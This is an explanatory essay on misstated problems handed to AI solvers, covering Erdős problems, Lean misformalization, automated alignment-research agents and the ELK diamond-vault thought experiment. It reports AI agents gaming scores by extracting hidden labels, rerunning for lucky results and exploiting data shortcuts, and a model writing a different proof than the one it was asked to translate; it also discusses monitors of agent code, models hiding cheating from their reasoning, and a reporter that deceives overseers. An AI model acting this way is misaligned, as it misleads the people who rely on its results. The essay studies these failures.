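Mathematicians have recently given AI solvers hundreds of precisely stated problems and compared the answers with what the problems' posers wanted to know. In one study, a solver from Google DeepMind gave 63 correct answers, but 50 of them did not answer the question the poser intended. Nobody has measured how often this happens with the alignment problems in the earlier sections.

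### What a checked proof guarantees

Some of these solvers write their proofs in Lean. A Lean problem is a statement followed by the placeholder "sorry", which the solver must replace with a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of Lean problems hosted by Google DeepMind. Accepted proofs may use only three standard axioms and may not still contain "sorry". The kernel could have bugs, and a solver might change the meaning of the notation around a statement, so the maintainers also use separate checking tools and inspect proofs by hand.

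A proof that passes Lean's check establishes the statement under Lean's definitions, which may differ from those a mathematician would assume. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The expression 1 / 2 · 2 equals 1 if the numbers are fractions, but 0 if they are natural numbers, because 1 / 2 then rounds down to 0. The kernel, which checks the proof, has no information about whether the writer meant fractions or natural numbers.

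Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. Suppose a problem asks which whole numbers are the sum of two squares. A solver could answer "the numbers that are the sum of two squares" and prove this in one line, and Lean would accept the proof. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Lean can check that an answer leads to a valid proof but not that the answer is mathematically meaningful, so somebody has to read the answer.

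### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom began collecting on a website in 2023. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave the 700 problems that the website still listed as open to Aletheia, an AI agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and has its own checker, which discards answers that look wrong.

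It returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians set 12 aside as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200:

| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Seventy-nine per cent of the correct answers missed the purpose, but those 50 answers amount to only about 7 per cent of the 700 problems. The first share is higher because a faulty or misread statement is often much easier than the intended one, and a solver that tries every problem will succeed more often on the easy ones.

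Feng and colleagues attribute most of the 50 to conventions about technical terms. The team had not given Aletheia the explanations of these terms on Bloom's website, and Aletheia often chose another valid meaning. One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two functions f and g. Additive convolution adds up f(a) · g(b) over all pairs with a + b = n, while Dirichlet convolution does so for pairs with a · b = n. If both functions equal 1 for every positive whole number, the result at n = 6 is 5 with the first definition and 4 with the second. Other faults came from statements that were miscopied or missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own writing.

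Of the 13 intended problems that Aletheia answered, eight already had published solutions. Aletheia had found five of these, and people later found the other three. The remaining five answers seemed to be new, though three of them solved only part of a problem. The experts thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself. The team was surprised that checking the proofs took less time than finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem Erdős had in mind.

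AI systems have since solved harder problems. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes one that had eluded prominent mathematicians until somebody gave it to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. But AI systems solve few of the problems that an expert has selected. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

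### A faulty statement with a difficult solution

Erdős 75 is a problem about infinite graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and its chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed so that no two joined points share a colour. The problem is to find a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ1, the smallest uncountable infinity, but whose finite parts have very small chromatic numbers. More exactly, for any ε above 0 and all large enough n, every part with n points must contain more than n^(1−ε) points with no lines between them.

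Aletheia answered correctly that such a graph exists. It used a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020 to get a graph in which any n points need at most log₂ log₂ n + 3 colours. Some colour therefore covers at least n / (log₂ log₂ n + 3) of those points. No lines join points of the same colour, so for large n this set of unjoined points is larger than the problem requires.

Another Google model solved a harder version, in which at least a fixed fraction of the n points must have no lines between them. Feng and colleagues had to repair one step by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

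The team learned from outside experts that this was not the intended problem, which also requires the graph to have exactly ℵ1 points. The second model's graph has 2^ℵ1 points, which is too many. The website had correctly copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated it. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

A surprisingly easy solution often reveals that a problem statement is faulty. In this case, the faulty statement was hard to solve, so the team found the error only because it asked specialists.

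### Three sources of misformalization

Translating a problem into Lean introduces further errors. *Formal Conjectures* uses the term "misformalization" for a formal statement that does not capture the intended mathematics. The collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures, and contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations. The paper divides them into three levels:

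- **Translation (252 cases).** The informal problem is clear, but the formal version is wrong. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of x^i is odd for every i. In Lean, every coefficient above the polynomial's degree is 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition.
- **Underspecified (23 cases).** The informal problem is accurate but leaves out a detail. One of Ben Green's problems takes two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N^0.49 members. It asks whether adding a member of one to a member of the other must give a composite number at least once. The formal version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets contain only 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green was asking about large N.
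- **Source (16 cases).** The informal problem is not what its author intended. In 15 of these cases somebody had reported the problem wrongly, and in the other, Erdős 728, the mathematics in the source was at fault.

Anyone who knows Lean can see most translation errors by comparing the formal version with the written problem. This comparison doesn't work for a source error, because the two may match perfectly.

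Formalization can also improve the original problem. Erdős 978 is the question of whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values free of (k − 2)th powers, meaning that no prime to that power divides them. Repeated attempts to formalize the problem showed that it needed more conditions. For example, if k is 5 and every value of f is divisible by 8, which is 2³, the answer is trivially no. The revised problem excludes such polynomials and requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two.

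The maintainers also use AI provers to look for errors. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find misformalizations. For example, it found a trivial solution to a draft of Erdős 918. The draft required certain parts of a graph to have a chromatic number of exactly ℵ0, the size of the set of whole numbers, but one of Erdős's two papers on the problem also allows smaller values.

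This method finds only errors that make a statement easy enough for the prover to settle. The maintainers later audited 100 statements they had released as a fixed test of provers and found that at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems and no easier than intended, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. None of the 100 statements were open conjectures, which may have a different error rate, but a proof of an open conjecture prompts the maintainers to check whether it was stated correctly.

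### Two faults in Erdős 124

In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave a formal version of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, and Aristotle found a proof within hours. Nguyễn (2025) shared the news on a forum for Lean users in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

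One fault was in Erdős's own statement of the problem. Bloom explained on the forum that Erdős had asked two versions of the question, a harder one in a 1996 paper with three co-authors and an easier one in two problem collections he published alone in 1997. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from a known result. Aristotle solved this easier version, and Bloom thought its proof had no bearing on the harder one.

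The other fault was in the formalization. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis. An extra hypothesis usually weakens a theorem by restricting it to fewer cases, but Aristotle's proof never used this one, so the proof also works without it. Removing the hypothesis would therefore not have turned the easier problem into the harder one.

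It is still unclear which version Erdős wanted in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős knew the easy solution and had miswritten the problem. He also noted weak evidence against this, since the 1996 paper does not mention the easy solution, which suggests its authors overlooked it.

### How mathematicians repaired Erdős 728

Erdős 728 had a happier outcome. It involves factorials, where n! means 1 · 2 · 3 · … · n. The problem asks how large a + b − n can be if

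a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!

Erdős asked whether a! · b! can divide n! · (a + b − n)! when a + b − n exceeds C · log n, for any constant C, with a and b both larger than some fixed fraction of n. For example, with a = 4, b = 3 and n = 6, a + b − n is 1, and 4! · 3! = 144 divides 6! · 1! = 720.

As written, this problem has a trivial solution. If a, b and n are all equal, both sides are n! · n!, so the first divides the second, and the gap is n, which is larger than C · log n once n is large. The corrected version in the Lean collection excludes such cases by also requiring the gap to be less than C′ · log n, for a larger constant C′.

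*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how the problem statement was repaired. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had produced from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The website's statement of the problem was vague, and forum participants decided that the proof was only a partial result because it might not address the intended version. They then agreed on what the problem should be. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the agreed version, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof.

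The final theorem is that for any constants 0 < C1 < C2 and 0 < ε < 1/2, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with a and b between εn and (1 − ε)n and a gap between C1 · log n and C2 · log n. A search found no earlier solution, but Feng and colleagues, who include Barreto, caution that the argument seems to draw on earlier work by Carl Pomerance. Within about two days of the first proof, people had repaired the statement and an AI system had solved the repaired version.

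### Statements written before the proof

Formal statements work well when experts have checked them in advance. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude Fable to help find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when polynomial maps can be reversed. He also announced a solution to the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a certain geometric structure. According to *Formal Conjectures*, both statements were already in its collection, and formal proofs based on those statements confirmed the results.

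This is stronger evidence than a solver's proof of a statement it formalized itself. The people who wrote these statements did not know what the solution would look like, so they could not have shaped the statements to fit it, even by accident.

OpenAI used the collection in the same way for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Problems is to determine whether these equations always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can stop being smooth in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid, which would establish two of the four alternatives in the official problem. The Lean version of the proof uses the collection's statement, changing only imports, labels and notation.

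### Whether the Lean proof matches the written one

OpenAI also published a written proof. In October 2026, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argued in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not show that the written one is correct, because the two use different arguments.

In a simple first example, GPT-6 Astra was given an incorrect proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and the model was asked to write that argument in Lean. It instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which does not support the argument it was supposed to translate.

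They also found similar differences between the written Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function in terms of the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs m + 5. A second estimate, on pressure, has a different bound and a substantially different derivation in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Their criticism is therefore compatible with what *Formal Conjectures* reports about the statement. The mismatches are not evidence of an error either, since a weaker lemma can be enough to prove the same theorem. However, OpenAI describes its repository as formalizing "the results presented in" the papers, which could mean only the main theorems or the intermediate results as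 well.

How much the difference matters depends on why someone wanted a proof. Lean is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who wants to understand why fluids break down needs a correct argument that people can follow. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medallists in September 2026, that calls problem solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. By that standard, a proof that nobody can read would solve the problem without achieving much of its purpose.

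They also argue that no AI system can always translate mathematics faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which some equation has no solution. If the equation has a solution for every number, n does not exist. But a standard Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean may still accept a theorem about n. They prove that no algorithm can recognize every such case, even if it could solve the halting problem (determining whether any given program will eventually stop). This result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary textbooks.

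In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, mostly using other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. According to Meta's paper, 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books had a formal version. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, examined that book and could not find an accurate formal version of any of them. This is one reader's judgement of one book, but it suggests that AI checkers cannot yet replace people who know what a statement should mean.

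### What carries over to alignment

Experts in mathematics can usually work out what a flawed problem statement was meant to ask. They know the field's conventions, can compare several papers by the same author, and can assume that the author didn't mean to ask a trivial question. Forum participants quickly repaired Erdős 728 this way. Alignment researchers often have no comparable standard for judging what a problem should say. Burns and colleagues wanted a probe that finds what a language model believes, but no earlier paper gives the correct definition of a model's beliefs.

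Alignment researchers also can't count on an easy solution to reveal that a problem was misstated. The utility indifference formula took considerable work to find and came with several theorems, much like the solutions to the faulty version of Erdős 75. Soares and colleagues found the formula's failures by asking what an agent using it would do, which they could do because they had posed the problem themselves.

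Aletheia's trouble with conventions probably carries over to alignment problems. A complexity theorist who works on one of UK AISI's subproblems without knowing the safety argument is in a similar position, as is an AI system working to raise an alignment score. Supplying the definitions would take little effort and might have prevented many of the 50 misdirected answers. It would not have helped with Erdős 75, because the paper that the website copied also lacked the missing condition.

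The work of reviewing answers will probably carry over to alignment problems too. Feng and colleagues needed specialists to decide which correct answers were useful, even though mathematical errors had already ruled out most of the 200. A more reliable solver would make fewer errors, leaving specialists more correct answers to compare with the original purpose.

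## What automated researchers did with a scored alignment problem

Many alignment questions can't be stated as theorems, so researchers sometimes give AI agents a score to raise instead. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that nine agents had raised one such score from 0.23 to 0.97 in five days. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on a larger commercial model, it made no measurable difference.

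### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns, who had led the work on CCS, and co-authors proposed weak-to-strong supervision in 2023 as a stand-in for that situation. A small model takes the human supervisor's place and labels examples, some of them wrongly. Researchers train a larger model on these labels and test it against correct answers. They hope the larger model will learn the task without learning the small model's mistakes.

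The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student with 64.6 per cent accuracy has a PGR of 4.6 / 20 = 0.23, and one with 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 19.4 / 20 = 0.97. EleutherAI, a research group, notes that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, gets 0. In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still get a fifth of the answers wrong.

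### Nine agents and 800 hours

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues used a small model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, as the teacher and a larger one, Qwen3-4B-Base, as the student. The main task was to decide which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The human result is a baseline from existing methods, so it doesn't show what people could have achieved in 800 hours.

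The agents worked separately but could read one another's findings and copy code. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned the PGR without revealing the correct labels. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

One method used CCS and scored 0.93. It decided which end of the probe's scale meant "better" by choosing the direction that agreed more often with the weak teacher. It then trained the student mainly on examples where the probe and the teacher agreed. The teacher's labels are unreliable, but they partly supply the connection between questions that the CCS loss lacks.

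### Shortcuts that broke the rules

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some agents relied on patterns in the data that happened to go with correct answers. Others repeated the training with different random settings and kept the luckiest result, used the returned scores to work out hidden labels, or obtained answers directly without the teacher. When the researchers patched the test environment, the agents found new shortcuts.

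Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. It recommends that people inspect an agent's methods as well as its results. Tests on unfamiliar data were not enough, because some methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on harder or newer questions. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

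Extracting hidden labels clearly broke the rules. Picking a lucky run is harder to classify, because the researchers allowed unlimited submissions. Even an agent using honest methods will tend to keep a version that did well partly by chance if it can compare many versions on the same test, so the score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

### Methods that fit one model or dataset

A method can follow every rule and still work only on the tasks the agents developed it on. To check this, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to maths and coding tasks, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's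 untrained judgement, which was much weaker for code.

The trial on a larger model was less successful. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the best method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model. Anthropic's announcement also describes the method tested as the most effective one. The technical report also gives a gain within the noise, 0.5 points, but identifies the method as one that had scored only 0.78 on the Qwen models. If the technical report is right, nobody tested Sonnet 4 with the method that had reached 0.97.

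The method in the trial corrects the teacher's labels by combining them with the student's own opinion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and labels reply A as better, while the student gives A only a 20 per cent chance. The probability that A is better is then

0.7 · 0.2 / (0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.8) ≈ 0.37

so the method changes the label to B. If the student had given A a 45 per cent chance, the result would be about 0.66 and the label would stay. According to the technical report, Sonnet 4's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only to choose between the letters A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out stronger opinions. One failed attempt with a simple prompt is limited evidence against the method, but it does show that the method depends on a condition that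 the Qwen models happened to meet.

### From a small teacher to human oversight

Even a method that worked on every model and dataset might not help people supervise a more capable AI system. Researchers need correct labels to calculate PGR. Weak-to-strong supervision stands in for a situation where people wouldn't have those labels, so they couldn't use PGR to check whether a method was working.

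Human mistakes may also be harder to filter out than a small model's, so a method that removes the small model's errors could leave human ones in place. A language model may represent people's misconceptions prominently, as Farquhar and colleagues argued when discussing probes, but it is less likely to represent the errors of a model with half a billion parameters.

Anthropic acknowledges that the problem it chose is unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. The company hopes that methods that generalize well could later train agents to judge "fuzzier" work, such as whether a research plan is sensible. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this step can be assumed to work, because nobody can directly check an agent's performance on tasks that people judge badly.

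### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The researchers used several measures for each problem. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, training each method they tried for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

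Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed:

(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the geometric mean is √(0.9 · 0.1) = 0.3. If it makes no progress on one of them, the geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore couldn't do well by concentrating on a single benchmark.

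Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20 per cent. The difference between the best ideas was smaller, as the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one. The researchers also could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

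They put more work into testing generalization than the April study did. They kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the original model on all ten. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison, including on models up to 4.7 times larger.

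Another experiment shows how much this depended on having several benchmarks. A team of agents that worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes) closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the agents had not optimized for, their method made the model worse on one, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent, and closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on the other.

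Near the top of the rankings, higher scores also stopped being a reliable sign of safer behaviour. The original model scored 7.5 for deception on Petri, where 10 is worst. A method from the middle of the rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The difference between the two is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues tested too few methods to say whether the gains level off.

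### Refusals and hidden costs

A model can do well on many safety benchmarks by refusing almost everything, since it then gives almost no harmful answers. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the researchers rejected any method that made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The agents' best accepted method scored 21.61. Every method that scored higher, including the top one at 48.02, failed this check because it made the model less helpful.

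The checks missed some losses of ability. In the main study, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Yet scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check used so few test questions that it could usually detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could rule out a collapse in a model's abilities but not a smaller decline.

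Cheating seems to have been less of a problem than in April. Before each training run, one AI monitor checked the agent's code against the rules and another compared the code with the agent's written plan. A later search of the records, including the agents' reasoning, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score. None of the flagged methods was among those the study reported. The count includes only cheating that the search could detect, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal attempts to cheat in their reasoning.

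In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This is closer to the situation that motivated the April study, because a weaker model was improving a stronger one. But the researchers used Petri both to guide the search and to measure the result, so the 65 per cent figure lacks the independent check that Petri provided in the main study. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

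### Two questions without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time, and asked it to write a paper. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

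The agents handled nearly all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers found their initial ideas sensible and similar to their own early approaches. The agents struggled when those ideas failed. One agent tried six ways to detect when new data differ from the data an AI model was built for, and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it turned to a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's work, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

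The other agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. Both agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, in the sense of misrepresenting results to support a better conclusion. The agents usually abandoned attractive claims that their experiments didn't support. But they settled for negative results early, which some collaborators thought came close to reward hacking. The instructions may have contributed to this, since they required a paper and didn't allow the agents to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

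Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Several of the study's leaders were already known to doubt that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, though that agent used up its whole budget in just over two days.

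Kirgis and colleagues' results are compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic's agents received a score after each attempt and could discard whatever scored badly. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. This is plausible when a server can rank the results. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to judge which evidence would answer the question, and running more experiments did not improve that judgement.

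### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Their co-author Jan Leike argues in his essay *Alignment is not solved* that many areas already have usable measures, such as PGR for weak-to-strong supervision and automated audits for the behaviour of released models. For other areas, he suggests researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimize for it, and revise it until it is hard to exploit.

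Revision can fix the faults that people notice, but Bowkis and colleagues object that a company might discover the others only after it had deployed a dangerous system. They cite the April study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimize a measure while people judge whether the results will hold elsewhere. People would still have to judge the results of better agents, just as they had to judge Aletheia's work on the Erdős problems even when its proofs were correct.

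Chen and colleagues reply that their setting is comparatively safe because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a fix works. This answers the concern about scoring errors. But people still chose the benchmarks, and the single-benchmark experiments showed that this choice can determine whether a method generalizes. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the effect of choosing a particular benchmark is hard to foresee.

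Adding more evaluations helps less if they share the same weaknesses. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people may overestimate the combined strength of evidence from AI systems with similar training. In the August study, Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, and ran and judged the Petri audits. If these models all fail to recognize a certain kind of deception, for example, a method could pass every check without removing it.

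## How a statement can be tested before it is handed over

Agents had already optimized for a single prompt injection benchmark when Chen and colleagues found that it was a poor guide. Finding such gaps before anyone starts work takes less effort. Sanity checks can expose a probe that detects the wrong feature, and provers can expose a conjecture that is trivially true, but these tests require running a model or a prover. Researchers can also test a statement on paper.

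### A diamond in a vault

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report facts it has worked out but that its output does not show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has so many moving parts that people can't follow the system's plans. The system therefore uses a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted footage, and the system carries out the plan with the best rating.

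A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake gets as good a rating as one that keeps the diamond safe. But the predictor must have accounted for the swap to predict the footage. The researchers want to train another component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious training data are easy cases, where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. A human simulator looks only at the plan and the footage, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that:

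| Situation | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe, and people can tell | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes the diamond | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Only the first two situations can provide reliable training data, because people would wrongly answer "yes" in the third. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and training could produce either. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel three of 1,000 examples, the direct translator disagrees with three labels and the human simulator with none.

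The CCS loss would not separate them either, since a person's mistaken beliefs about the diamond can be as consistent as the truth.

### Two rounds of proposal and counterexample

Christiano and colleagues search for a better training method by playing a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which that method could produce a bad reporter. The builder must then show that this world is implausible or that the method would work there, or else propose a different method.

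In one round, the builder suggests that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera's software has 100 discoverable flaws. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer and receives a penalty that a direct translator avoids.

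The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough observer, who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on the training data. Later, the AI system might tamper with the camera by using a fact about transistors that no human knows. Even the most thorough human observer would miss this, so the reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

In another round, the builder tries to use the order in which the predictor computes things. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond. A human simulator may have to wait for the rest of the footage, in case a later clue reveals the theft, such as a tear in a screen that the thief put in front of the camera. The builder therefore penalizes a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation behind the parts of the predictor that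 it reads.

The breaker now imagines a thief who first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to steal it. At that point, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it has computed either the truth or what people will believe can answer sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favours the dishonest reporter.

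### What the counterexamples contribute

The ELK problem statement describes the unwanted solution, a human simulator. Anyone who proposes a loss function has to explain why training would not find one, and can attempt this before running an experiment. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues had to construct their unwanted probes after Burns and colleagues had published a method.

The rules also limit arguments about what counts as a failure. The breaker has to describe a case where the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Swapping the diamond for a fake overnight counts, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there.

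In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and Xu worked, offered prizes for new methods. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample ARC had listed so far, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC presented a counterexample to each main family of proposals, and these families covered about 90 per cent of the submissions.

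One prizewinner considered a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. Suppose the tenth attempt is the first that is too quick for the camera to record. A human simulator would report a theft nine times and then report that the diamond is safe, even though the ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical. The prizewinner proposed penalizing such sudden changes. ARC replied that the predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter might also change its answers suddenly.

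This test defines failure much more clearly than success. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot specify precisely how a direct translator should match the predictor's concepts to human ones, or why such a match should exist. If a method survived the game, that would mean only that nobody had managed to break it, which depends on how inventive the people trying were.

### Whether the worst case is too strict

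The breaker may use any logically and physically possible world, however unlikely. In most of the examples, the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models will be messier. They also find it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. The game may therefore eliminate methods that would work on every model anyone builds.

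The limit on computation is another concern. One proposal uses AI assistants to teach people new science until they can understand tricks such as the one with transistors. Christiano and colleagues reject it partly because teaching people everything the vault's AI system knows might take far more computation than training that system. They want a solution that needs little extra computation, since developers may otherwise not use it. But a developer willing to use more computation could still find the proposal useful.

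The argument for assessing methods on paper is that a method may work on AI systems at about human level and fail soon afterwards, too quickly for researchers to find a replacement. Today's models may be too weak to show the failure in an experiment. Working on paper also lets researchers consider many methods in the time it would take to test one.

This is a good reason to look for worst-case solutions, but not to discard every method that has a counterexample. The probes that recovered correct answers from "quirky" models were useful on those models, even though they would lose the game quickly because the best of them learned from labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest using counterexamples to decide what to measure and watch for when applying an imperfect method.

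### ELK in 2026

In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25 per cent chance of enough progress within a year to substantially change the outlook. The worst-case problem is still unsolved. ARC now tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights.

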